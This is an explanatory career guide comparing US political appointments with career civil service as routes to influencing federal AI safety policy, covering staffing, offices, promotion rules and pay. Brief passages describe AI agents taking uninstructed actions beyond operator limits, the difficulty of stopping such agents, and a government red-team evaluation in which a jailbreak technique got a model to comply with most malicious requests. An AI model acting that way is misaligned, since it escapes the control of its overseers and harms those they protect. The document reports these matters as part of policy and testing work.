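# Political appointment or career civil service: choosing a government track to work on AI safety

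## The two kinds of government job and why the choice matters

The executive branch of the United States government, which carries out the laws Congress passes, hires people in two ways. The current administration picks political appointees and can remove them at any time, and they normally leave when that administration ends. Agencies hire career civil servants on merit, to serve under presidents of either party. AI safety here means reducing severe risks from artificial intelligence, such as its use in an attack or a loss of human control over it. People who want to do this work in the executive branch have to decide which kind of job to aim for.

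### Who works in the executive branch

Career staff outnumber political appointees by about five hundred to one. *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*, from the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, counts 2,035,344 federal employees in January 2026, excluding the Postal Service, foreign service officers and much of the intelligence community. Political appointees number roughly 4,000. The workforce has shrunk by a net 258,108 people since January 20, 2025, according to *Workforce Changes*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources department. Those data run to September 2026 and are still incomplete for the Defense Department.

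Agencies generally advertise career posts to the public, and the law requires them to hire and promote on merit, whatever the candidate's politics. Career employees can stay when the presidency changes hands and have protections against dismissal that appointees lack, though a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, removes most of those protections for career staff in posts that influence policy. Many career employees are paid on the General Schedule (GS), which runs from GS-1 to GS-15. Above GS-15 is the Senior Executive Service (SES), a corps of senior managers that includes both career officials and appointees.

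Career civil servants are nonpartisan, but they aren't free to pursue their own policies. *The US AI policy landscape*, a November 2025 guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that all White House staff, career or political, have to advance the administration's policies whatever their private views.

There are four long-standing kinds of appointee. The usual numbers below come from *Ready to Serve*, a guide for would-be appointees by the Center for Presidential Transition, which is part of the Partnership.

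- Senate-confirmed appointments, about 1,200. These are the heads of agencies and their top deputies, general counsels, US attorneys and most ambassadors.
- Presidential appointments without Senate confirmation, about 450. Senior White House aides and advisers belong here, though around two thirds of the posts are on boards, commissions and similar bodies, many of them part-time.
- Non-career SES appointments, about 750. These are senior managers just below the top appointees, who connect them with the rest of the workforce.
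- Schedule C appointments, about 1,550. This is the lowest tier, for confidential or policy roles under a more senior appointee, and it stretches from junior assistants to chiefs of staff.

Those figures predate a sharp rise. The Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* counts 2,928 Schedule C and non-career SES appointees in the government on July 31, 2026, nearly 400 more than the previous record, set under President Clinton. The total would now be near 4,600 if the other two kinds were at their usual numbers, but it is probably lower because Senate-confirmed officials have been leaving at record rates and the president has nominated few replacements. "Roughly 4,000" therefore remains a fair round number.

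The law caps political appointees at 10% of SES positions across the government but sets no cap on Schedule C. The SES cap counts vacant positions as well as filled ones, so appointees can exceed 10% of the executives actually at work when career executives leave and nobody replaces them. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* shows that the number of career executives fell from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026, when the 770 appointees in the SES made up 11.7% of the executives at work.

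President Trump added a fifth kind, Schedule G, by executive order on July 17, 2025. It covers temporary, non-career posts for people who make or advocate policy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said it was created because no existing category provided for such appointments. The Partnership doubts the need, since Schedule C already covers policy-determining posts. Its *Appointments off the books* (2026) reported that OPM's data for early October 2026 listed 25 Schedule G appointees, 22 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and that the first had started in August 2025. There may be more, because agencies have discretion over what they report.

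The main objection to Schedule G is that no regulation yet applies two of Schedule C's restrictions to it. OPM has to approve each Schedule C position, and agencies may not lend Schedule C appointees to the White House. OPM proposed a regulation applying such restrictions to Schedule G only in September 2026. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* that, according to OPM, the category rests on the executive order and on OPM's guidance to agencies. Schedule G hardly matters so far for someone looking for AI work.

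### The offices that matter for AI

A few offices make most federal decisions about severe AI risk. Several are in the Executive Office of the President, loosely called the White House, which has more than 20 offices and about 2,000 staff. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and has coordinated agencies' work on frameworks for managing AI risk and methods for testing AI systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agencies' budgets and regulations and has had a large part in deciding how the government buys and uses AI. The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates security policy among agencies, and a growing share of that work concerns AI.

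About 10% of the staff in the Executive Office, or around 225 people, are political appointees, according to 80,000 Hours. That is about fifty times the share in the executive branch as a whole, and the appointees hold the leading posts. Individual offices can differ widely from this average. OMB has long relied on career budget analysts. The NSC borrows much of its staff from other agencies through details, temporary assignments that let career employees work elsewhere while keeping their home posts. OSTP is small and mixes appointees with borrowed and career staff.

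The other offices on the list are in the departments, where career staff outnumber political appointees by a much wider margin. Two are in Commerce. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department's standards institute, leads the government's evaluations of American and foreign AI systems. Its work includes red-teaming models, or deliberately trying to make them do harm, to look for signs of dangerous misuse or loss of control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers export controls, including the rules on which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad and to whom.

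Political appointees, even counting Senate-confirmed officials, make up well under 1% of the people who work at Commerce. The Partnership found that 57 of the department's Schedule C and non-career SES appointees had left in the administration's first 18 months, and that these were 32.4% of all who had served there. That implies a total of about 176 such appointees. The department had 42,084 employees at the end of 2025, according to the Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026).

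The Department of Energy had 14,955 employees on the same date. It oversees the national laboratories, which house several of the largest American supercomputers, and it studies how AI could expose the power grid to attack. The Department of Defense, which the administration renamed the Department of War in September 2025, decides how the armed forces use AI in logistics, intelligence analysis and autonomous vehicles. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* lists Defense among the relevant departments, but it also describes significant potential for harm there and says 80,000 Hours has recommended few of its jobs.

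### What an AI safety job has to offer, and when

Someone who takes a government job to work on AI safety wants to influence a fairly small set of decisions: which models the government tests and for which dangers, what security it asks of the companies that build them, which chips may leave the country, and who acts first if an AI system causes a disaster or seems about to. 80,000 Hours recommends choosing a problem first and then looking for an office that can affect it. A person worried about AI systems escaping human control might look for a post with influence over safety evaluations before release, while someone more worried about conflict between states might look for one involving chip controls or international agreements.

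Some offices hold formal powers over these questions, as BIS does over exports. Others, including most White House offices, control little money and issue few binding rules. They influence policy by setting priorities and settling disputes between agencies. In an emergency, the White House can also act faster than almost anyone else in government. President Bush, for example, signed an order freezing terrorist organisations' assets 12 days after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

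That case is also an example of a policy window, a short period when a crisis or political shift makes new policy possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which vastly expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the same attacks. In 1906 it passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his novel about the meatpacking industry. Nobody can schedule these windows, and people who start learning a subject after one opens are usually too late to shape the policy. When COVID-19 struck, officials turned to specialists who had spent years on biosecurity.

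Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help a person get later jobs. A first job in Congress spent mostly answering phones can provide more of it than a junior post with "AI" in the title, because the person learns how policy gets made and meets the people who make it. Flexibility is also career capital, and a person can lose it without noticing by working for or donating to one party.

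There may be little time to prepare for the most important AI decisions. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who expect them within three to five years should move into AI work early and keep building career capital as they go. Neither kind of government job fits that timeline well. An appointee who starts in late 2026 would normally leave in January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. A career civil servant who starts at the same time would still be there, but might be too junior to take part in the decisions.

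The choice is between the greater influence of a political appointment and the continuity of a civil service career. 80,000 Hours judges appointees' jobs more impactful because appointees set strategy while civil servants mostly carry it out, but adds that an appointee nearly always needs ties to the party in the White House and leaves when that party does. A career civil servant keeps the post, expertise and working relationships when the president changes, but usually needs a long time to reach a senior position, so 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step. *U.S. Executive branch appointments*, an anonymous post that a career civil servant wrote for an online effective altruism forum between the first Trump administration and Biden's, drew the same contrast and warned that serving in one party's administration would probably close off most opportunities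 in the other's.

These are the judgments of experienced advisers, and neither guide measures influence directly. Seniority and office matter as much as whether a job is political or career, at least below the top level, which appointees nearly always occupy. A Schedule C scheduler is a political appointee but may have no say over policy, while a career manager in charge of a testing programme can decide much of how the government examines a dangerous model.

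This choice is unusually American. Most other advanced democracies have a few dozen to a few hundred political appointees, according to the Partnership for Public Service. In Britain, elected politicians run the departments as ministers, and each can bring in only a few special advisers, the nearest British equivalent of Schedule C appointees. Nearly every other government post in AI policy there is in the civil service, so a British candidate mostly chooses between joining the civil service and working on policy from outside.

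## What appointees and career staff can change in AI policy

Political appointees have most of their influence on AI policy before a decision, when someone has to choose which questions reach the president and draft what he signs. Career officials have more of theirs afterwards, when the decision has to be turned into rules, tests or guidance, though the division isn't strict.

### How an appointee affects policy

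The president and his senior appointees decide what the rest of the government works on. In Trump's first term, the government's chip policy towards China was mainly to blacklist particular firms, such as Huawei. The Biden administration then restricted whole categories of advanced chips, and in 2025 Trump rolled back the broad controls, as 80,000 Hours recounts. Senior appointees can change a policy completely by setting the agenda, but the next president's appointees can do the same.

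Less senior appointees gain influence by drafting. Executive orders and strategies usually go through the interagency process, in which every department with a stake in the subject comments on a draft. The comments often conflict, and the official who keeps the master text, or "holds the pen", decides which ones to accept. That official therefore settles disputes between departments far larger than his own office. Appointees also tend to have better access to principals, the department heads and top presidential aides who can tell a reluctant agency to act.

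Dean Ball's time at OSTP is an unusually well-documented example. Ball, who writes about AI policy, joined the office as a senior policy adviser in mid-April 2025 and announced his departure on August 11, according to MeriTalk. While there, he was the main author of the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 AI strategy. He described the writing process in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave a few weeks after leaving.

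Since OSTP has almost no formal power, Ball prepared by asking former OSTP staff, going back to President Clinton's second term, how they had got things done. He also visited the agencies he would work with. He had expected to need a grander title, but found that below the very top nobody cared about titles. White House officials work to very short deadlines, so they invited people who could give them useful advice immediately. This helped Ball, who knew AI well, because many of his colleagues were new to it.

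The plan contains more than 90 recommendations, nearly all for specific agencies to carry out with their existing legal powers and funding. Ball had done most of the research before he joined, so by late April, roughly two weeks after he arrived, he had a draft that was about 75% the same as the final version. Negotiations with agencies took the next two and a half months.

Ball had unusual freedom to design that negotiation. He sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it and the other recommendations under the same objective, which created between 20 and 40 small interagency processes running in parallel. White House offices saw the whole plan about a month before its release, while the agencies saw it only shortly before. Ball wanted to prevent leaks and to avoid comments on the entire strategy from career staff whose expertise he had no way to judge. He also had an AI system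 simulate the agencies' objections, so he would have an answer ready when a veteran official told him something wasn't feasible.

Agencies didn't have to follow the recommendations, so Ball and his colleagues tried to make them take the plan seriously by winning over agency leaders beforehand and having the president, the vice president and five cabinet secretaries launch it. For the period after the launch, Ball recommended deadlines and scheduled visits by senior officials, which force people to finish things. If an agency still stalled, the last resort was a call to the White House chief of staff.

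Ball didn't stay for that stage. He told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that implementation takes an entirely separate set of skills, which he lacked. Lynne Parker, a more experienced OSTP official who had worked on AI in Trump's first term, also left after the plan's release (FedScoop, *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*). In June 2026, Ball told Axios that he would lead a new team at OpenAI working on the company's AI policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

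His account is good evidence of how one person can shape a strategy in four months, but weaker evidence that the strategy changed what agencies did. He said agencies had begun to cite the plan and ask for OSTP's views, but he was describing his own work, and only two or three weeks of that work came after the plan was published.

Several of the recommendations relate to severe risks, including having intelligence agencies monitor what Chinese AI companies' best models can do, building high-security data centres for government use, enforcing chip export controls more strictly, and exploring ways to verify where exported chips are. Ball thought the White House was a poor place to develop ideas like these and advised arriving with them fully worked out, so much of an appointee's useful work may happen before the appointment.

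Luck also played a part. In late May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was running both the NSC and the State Department, reorganised the council. Many of its technology tasks passed to OSTP by default, and the AI tasks went to Ball. He thought the change strengthened OSTP inside the White House but perhaps weakened it with the departments, because a position shared by White House offices had carried more weight when the NSC was among them.

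### The newest appointee-led posts

The most influential office can change within a single administration. When Ball left OSTP, it had 25 or 30 people, while his former colleagues estimated that it had about 150 under Biden. The White House was also leaving more decisions to cabinet secretaries. Biden's White House staff had reportedly been heavily involved in writing the export controls on AI chips. Ball told Statecraft that the usual attitude under Trump was that the rule belonged to the Commerce Department. Someone who wanted to work on chip controls had reason to prefer the White House in 2023 and BIS in 2025.

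In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy as head of a "Super Intelligence Force". The name follows an order Trump had signed days earlier replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later served as US attorney in Manhattan, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He has worked on cybersecurity but isn't an AI specialist. The administration's first AI "czar", an informal title for an official who coordinates one subject across the government, was the venture capitalist David Sacks.

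Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the director of OPM. All are political appointees, and they report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The group has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do about them. The report is due around the beginning of February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. The group's charter also covers how the government learns of AI breaches and other incidents, and how it could respond better under existing law.

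No one has announced any new legal powers for the Force. Its importance will depend on whether Trump acts on the report, as was true of the Action Plan. Clayton may have little time for it. On November 23, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would also run the White House cyber office temporarily, while Kirsten Davies, the nominee for national cyber director, seeks Senate confirmation. With three jobs, he will have to rely on others to do the drafting, and they could have a role much like Ball's.

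The Justice Department has a counterpart, a task force that Attorney General Todd Blanche created on October 13. Two of his senior deputies, both appointees, chair it. It is meant to coordinate investigations and prosecutions over the misuse of AI and to recommend which threats to public safety to prioritize, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The FBI and the department's legal divisions each send a representative. Prosecutors are to tell the task force about AI cases when it asks, but can skip this in urgent situations, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The appointees set the priorities, but prosecutors keep much of the judgment about individual cases.

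### How a career official affects policy

Busy appointees depend on career officials who know the file, so those officials can shape a decision before it reaches them by choosing which options to put in the memo and how much background to include. Ball complained to Statecraft that, as an appointee, he got policy recommendations to approve within two hours, without the extensive context behind them, and he called this the real "deep state". A more helpful official could use the same position to explain the options properly.

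Career staff also provide institutional memory. OSTP's staff turns over so heavily that Ball had to call former employees to learn how his own office worked. A career official in an agency remembers which approach failed last time, and knows which lawyer will object and whom to call in the intelligence agencies. Ball thought carrying out the Action Plan required people with these relationships, and said he had barely gotten to work with the intelligence agencies before he left.

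Appointees and career staff mostly influence details that presidents don't read. A president may order an agency to evaluate dangerous AI systems, but officials then have to define "dangerous", choose the tests and decide what counts as failing. Export controls similarly depend on technical thresholds and how licensing officers apply them.

An agency's definition can determine how an AI failure is classified. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The document introduces the term "SI control incident" for when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so breaks through the limits its operator set. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*,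 an AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and it doesn't count as the main cause of a control incident.

A company that adopts this definition has to look into cases where its own model departed from its task, even if there was no intruder. The practices also include assessing risks before a training run and starting only when the company's leadership is satisfied. Many people worried about losing control of AI have asked for something close to this, though no company has to comply.

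NIST prepares guidance like this slowly. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, companies, universities and civil society. It published the findings in November along with plans to update federal cybersecurity guidance, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported. Participants had pointed out that disconnecting one computer may not stop an AI agent that has access to several connected services. Technical staff who organise such a workshop and write up its findings influence which problems the later guidance addresses.

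### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The government's AI testing body has had three names and at least four leaders in three years. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023 and placed it in NIST. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from Biden's White House economic staff and started in February 2024. Its first chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, was a long-serving NIST scientist. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release.

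Kelly left in February 2025, soon after the change of president, and Tabassi later left NIST too. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it more work on national security and foreign AI. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the institute kept testing models. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

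The CAISI director's job became much less stable in 2026. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost it in April within days of his appointment. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising where he used to work. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary. NIST director Arvind Raman has been acting head since then.

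Raman's post at NIST is a Senate-confirmed appointment, but news reports don't give the legal category of Burns's job or Fall's. In practice the directorship has worked like a political post, since the White House could remove Burns almost immediately and Fall came from a job advising the deputy secretary of commerce. A person who wants to lead the centre should probably expect political vetting, however the job is advertised.

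The work below the director has been steadier. By July 2026 the centre was examining unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, up from two companies in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In February 2025, the month Kelly left, Scale AI signed a research agreement with the institute. The agreement led in October 2026 to DualChem, a benchmark that tests whether AI models give help in chemistry that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes how government experts advised on the benchmark's scope and on how to classify its questions. The project took 20 months and continued through both renamings.

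The centre was renamed for a second time in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that November that the centre had lost staff, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said a White House office had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that White House officials would soften findings to please the industry, while others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

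The centre's small budget seriously limits what it can do. It received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026, and its British counterpart gets about eight times as much. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year, though he thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, supported a larger budget and spoke of attracting experts for "tours of duty". Technical specialists who come for a few years don't fit neatly into either career track, and the centre may need them more than it needs lifelong officials.

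### What survived Biden's AI order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on October 30, 2023. It gave agencies many tasks and required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a regulation to require regular reports but never completed it.

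Other parts survived the change of administration. Following the order, OMB had told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and apply safeguards to risky uses of AI. In April 2025 Trump's OMB replaced those instructions but kept the officers and a shorter set of safeguards for what it called high-impact uses. The National Science Foundation continued a pilot programme, launched under the order, that gives researchers access to computing power, and the Action Plan endorsed it. Revoking the order didn't abolish the AI Safety Institute, which Biden had announced the same week but hadn't created through the order.

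Career and technical staff kept these programmes running, but couldn't have if the new appointees had wanted to close them. Lutnick chose to rename the institute, and the Action Plan, which Ball drafted, then gave it the work of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. The programmes that survived generally had an agency to house them and were of some use to the new administration. The reporting requirement, by contrast, rested only on the president's order, and the new administration didn't want the burden it placed on companies.

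A separate Biden order, from January 2025, encouraged data centres on federal land. Trump's administration rescinded that order too, and Ball wanted to put less emphasis on federal land. But the agencies still had the legal power to use it, and in September 2025 the Energy Department invited proposals for AI data centres at the Idaho National Laboratory. Statecraft noted that applicants had to include a security plan. Some outside experts had supported offering federal land in large part because the government could require better security from developers in return.

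### Evidence from other parts of government

Political scientists have compared appointees and career officials using more data than the AI cases provide. David Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, used the scores out of 100 that OMB gave federal programmes under President George W. Bush for their purpose, planning, management and results. He controlled for differences in the programmes and agencies, and found that programmes under politically appointed bureau chiefs scored about five or six points lower in his main comparisons than those under career chiefs.

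Lewis found that the appointees were better educated on average and had more varied experience, including in business, but neither was related to the scores. Career managers had spent longer in the bureau and stayed longer in the job, and both were associated with better performance. The comparison is observational, and presidents may send appointees to programmes that already have problems. The scores also came from a Republican White House, though it had little reason to mark down its own appointees.

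Lewis's findings apply best to CAISI, which has a defined task and a single manager. They give reason to worry about turnover like that of 2026. They apply much less to someone in Ball's position, who was changing policy and managed no programme. A programme can also score well on management while pursuing the wrong goal.

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to study career officials who serve under a president of the other party. Appointees changed with the presidency, but the paper found no such cycle among career staff, so at any time many civil servants were working for a president they probably hadn't voted for.

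One study measured how serving under a president of the other party affects the performance of officials who oversee government contracts. It compared the same official's contracts before and after the presidency changed party, which rules out the possibility that Democrats and Republicans simply differ in ability. Cost overruns were higher under a president of the other party by about 8% of the average overrun, which is much less than 8% of a contract's price. The study's best explanation was lower morale.

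This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a career official who disagrees with the president would probably become somewhat less effective but not useless. But overruns are a narrow measure, and someone writing tests for dangerous AI systems may care enough about the subject to work just as hard under either party. Political disagreement may also do more damage in policy work, where leaders can ignore advice from people they distrust. The data end in 2019, before the dismissals and loss of job protections of 2025, so the finding that career staff stay in their jobs may no longer hold.

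### Whether staff have any discretion

A sceptic might say that none of these mechanisms matters much, because appointees and career staff both have to carry out the president's policy, and a person worried about AI can do little in an administration that doesn't share that worry. Appointees also go through a vetting interview that career staff don't. According to Ball, the personnel office asked candidates to predict the president's position on issues they had never discussed with him, such as who should be liable for harm from AI.

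But instructions are rarely complete. 80,000 Hours argues that much of a policy's effect depends on how agencies interpret, implement and enforce it, and that the White House often can't monitor this closely. For example, the order of September 29, 2026 on "super intelligence" told agencies to use the new term in official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The incident practices that NIST and its partners published 17 days later use the term throughout. The order did not address the content of those practices, and the agencies filled them with advice on containing AI systems that escape their operators' control.

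This didn't require anyone at the top to disagree, and it doesn't show that staff could have published the same advice against the administration's wishes. Staff have the most discretion where leaders have no firm view or share their goal, and much less once leaders take an interest, as Burns's removal suggests. It would also be wrong for an unelected official to use that discretion to obstruct a lawful policy, and doing so would give the next appointees good reason to exclude career staff from decisions, as Ball partly did when he sent each agency only its own share of the Action Plan.

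## How long each route takes to reach influence

An appointee can influence policy within weeks of starting, as Dean Ball did with the AI Action Plan. But someone who wants an appointment may first wait years for an administration that will hire them. People can apply for career civil service jobs at almost any time, but they usually spend years moving up before they have much influence.

### Moving up the grades

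A new employee's starting grade depends on their education and experience. A bachelor's degree normally qualifies someone for GS-5 or GS-7, a master's for GS-9 and a doctorate for GS-11. Officials who run a team or a programme are more often at GS-14 or GS-15.

Policy analysts and most other professional staff skip the even-numbered grades until they reach GS-11. A master's graduate who starts at GS-9 therefore needs five promotions to reach GS-15: to GS-11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. Since the early 1950s, the time-in-grade rule had generally required 52 weeks of service before each promotion, so reaching GS-15 took at least five years. Under that rule, someone who started in mid-2027 could have reached GS-15 in mid-2032 at the earliest.

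On October 19, 2026, OPM published a regulation abolishing that rule, as Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reported. New regulations normally take effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. RedState's *Federal Personnel Office Shocks the System* (2026) quotes OPM's director, Scott Kupor, arguing for the change with the example of an employee who masters her job in six months and impresses her supervisor but can't move up until the year is over.

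The five-year minimum still mostly applies to the graduate in the example, because a separate experience requirement remains. According to the proposal for the change, OPM's *Elimination of time in grade* (2026), a candidate for promotion still needs at least a year of specialized experience as difficult as work at the next lower grade, or in some cases the equivalent education. Someone straight out of a master's programme has no experience at the GS-11 level and will usually get it by working at GS-11 for a year.

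The change most helps people who were hired below their level. An engineer with several years at an AI company might take a GS-11 job because nothing better was open. Her earlier work, even if unpaid, can count as specialized experience. Her agency may now promote her as soon as it is satisfied that she can do the harder job, whereas before she had to complete a year at GS-11 first.

The repeal may not speed up promotions in general, because agencies can keep a waiting period of their own. At China Lake, a Navy site in California that tested broad pay bands in place of grades, OPM found that employees at first moved up more slowly than people on the General Schedule. The repeal also may not last. OPM published a similar one in 2008, under President Bush, and withdrew it in August 2009, under President Obama, before it took effect.

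Promotion to the higher grades has always been limited more by vacancies and competition than by waiting time. Agencies often advertise a job with a "career ladder", for instance from GS-9 to GS-12 or GS-13, and an employee who performs well can move up it without competing. To rise beyond the top of the ladder, the employee must compete for a vacancy. Going from GS-9 to GS-15 in ten years would be fast. The many departures since January 2025 may have opened some senior posts, but agencies have also left posts empty or abolished them.

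With the waiting period gone, an employee's assignments will matter more. Noël Tarquinii, a former federal head of human resources, argues in *OPM is ending a promotion rule* (2026) that managers should pay closer attention to who gets the work that makes people competitive for promotion. Someone who cares about AI risk therefore has reason to ask, before accepting a job, whether it includes work on model testing or chip controls, since a year of unrelated work may not count towards the next grade in that field.

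Federal hiring took about 100 days on average in the years before 2025, and Trump signed an order on his first day back in office that set a target of under 80. Jobs that need a top-secret clearance can take many months longer. Someone who begins applying at the end of 2026 might reasonably hope to start work in mid-2027.

### Starting higher

Entering at a higher level is the surest way to shorten the career route. 80,000 Hours advises against the civil service, but makes exceptions for people with a lot of relevant career capital from outside government and for civil servants who are already fairly senior. It also says that policy master's degrees, law degrees and relevant PhDs can let people start at a higher level. A specialist who enters at GS-13 skips three of the graduate's five promotions.

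Time-in-grade rules didn't apply to outsiders, or to General Schedule employees who competed for a publicly advertised post. An analyst with the right experience could already move up more than one grade at once by applying in open competition. That is still worth trying where an agency keeps its own waiting period for internal promotions.

Several hiring authorities can speed up entry. OPM's *Human resources flexibilities for recruiting and retaining information technology cyber artificial intelligence* mentions a government-wide direct-hire authority for certain AI and other technical posts, which lets agencies skip much of the usual ranking of applicants. Agencies can also bring students in sooner, though not at a higher level. According to FEDmanager's *OPM Finalizes Student Hiring Rule; Tech Force Offers Coming Soon*, they can hire students at GS-11 or below and make them permanent once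 they have a degree and have worked 640 hours, or about 16 full-time weeks.

Degrees may come to count for less. In March 2026 Kupor told a House committee that he wanted to roll back education requirements and set people's level by performance (Bloomberg Government, *Trump HR Chief Wants to End Time, Education-Based Promotions*, 2026). If agencies go along, a self-taught AI researcher could enter at a higher grade than today, and a two-year master's degree would be harder to justify as a way to gain a grade or two.

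### How appointees get in and how long they stay

In the days after Barack Obama's election in 2008, 253,000 people sent in résumés, according to *U.S. Executive branch appointments*. With about 4,000 posts to fill, that was roughly 63 résumés per post, or about 110 if we count only the Schedule C and non-career SES posts, which are the realistic ones for most applicants.

These ratios are a poor guide to any one person's chances. Many applicants had little relevant experience, and more posts fall vacant during a term. But applicants without connections do worse than average, because people who worked on the campaign or already know a senior official have a large advantage. According to the same post, young appointees under Obama and Trump typically came in through such ties, and an appointment is "somewhat of a long shot" for early-career people with neither a connection nor a well-developed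 area of expertise.

Expertise is the more promising way in for someone whose subject is AI, as it was for Ball. But an expert still needs someone inside government to notice them, and there is no public list of openings to apply to. The Center for Presidential Transition suggests using the Plum Book, a government directory of leadership posts and the people who hold them, to see which jobs exist.

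The appointment process is slow and intrusive. A candidate sends a résumé to the president's personnel office or the transition team, has interviews, and fills in forms for a background investigation and financial disclosure. Ethics officials may require the candidate to sell investments. Vetters also read what candidates have published. A civil servant wrote *U.S. Executive branch appointments* anonymously because of advice that anything published under a real name could come up in an appointment process.

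The next president takes office on January 20, 2029. Candidates will gather policy advisers in 2027 and 2028, so anyone who wants a political appointment at the start of that administration has to meet the people around the candidates well before the election. Someone the current administration would accept can start sooner, but would have about two years to work before it ends.

Few appointees stay for a whole term. As noted earlier, the Commerce Department lost about a third of its Schedule C and non-career SES appointees in 18 months. If the rest leave at the same rate, half will be gone after roughly two and a half years, and probably sooner, since some started late in the period. An appointee who stays as briefly as Ball did can have time to write a strategy but will rarely see it carried out.

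### What the jobs pay

Pay is similar on both routes at similar seniority. In 2024, Schedule C salaries in Washington ran from $29,299 to $191,900, and non-career SES salaries from $147,649 to $221,900, according to the Center for Presidential Transition. A career employee in the middle of GS-14 in Washington earns $163,104 in 2026. White House jobs often pay less than agency jobs because the White House has a tight salary budget. Many agencies don't pay for an appointee's move to Washington. Both routes pay much less than the leading AI companies offer experienced researchers.

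In May 2026 Trump approved far higher salaries, of up to $400,000, for as many as 400 positions under a power called critical position pay. The White House's *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce* reserves these positions for investment programmes related to national security, and lists investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals as the intended recruits. OPM's *Critical pay critical talent and critical minerals* gives the departments of War and Commerce, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank as examples of agencies that can use the power.

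Most AI safety jobs probably don't qualify. An engineer who assesses a federal investment in chip factories might, but someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour wouldn't, because that isn't work on an investment programme. The tester could in principle get ordinary critical position pay, which OPM has suggested for fields such as cybersecurity, data and research. NAGE Federal, a union for federal employees, says this pay is normally capped at the salary of a cabinet secretary, which was $246,400 in 2024, and that the law allows no more than 800 such positions across the government. Agencies have used the power sparingly, according to OPM's *Final regulations for critical position pay authority*, so the hope of getting it is a poor reason to choose a route.

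### AI forecasts and the presidential calendar

Whether five or ten years is too long depends on when the important decisions about AI will come, and forecasters disagree about this by decades.

One of the faster forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Task length is usually measured as the time a skilled person would need for tasks the system completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, put the best model it examined in March 2026 at 16 hours or more (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If that pace continued, then by January 2029, when the next president takes office, AI systems would be able to do tasks that would take a person one and a half to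 three years.

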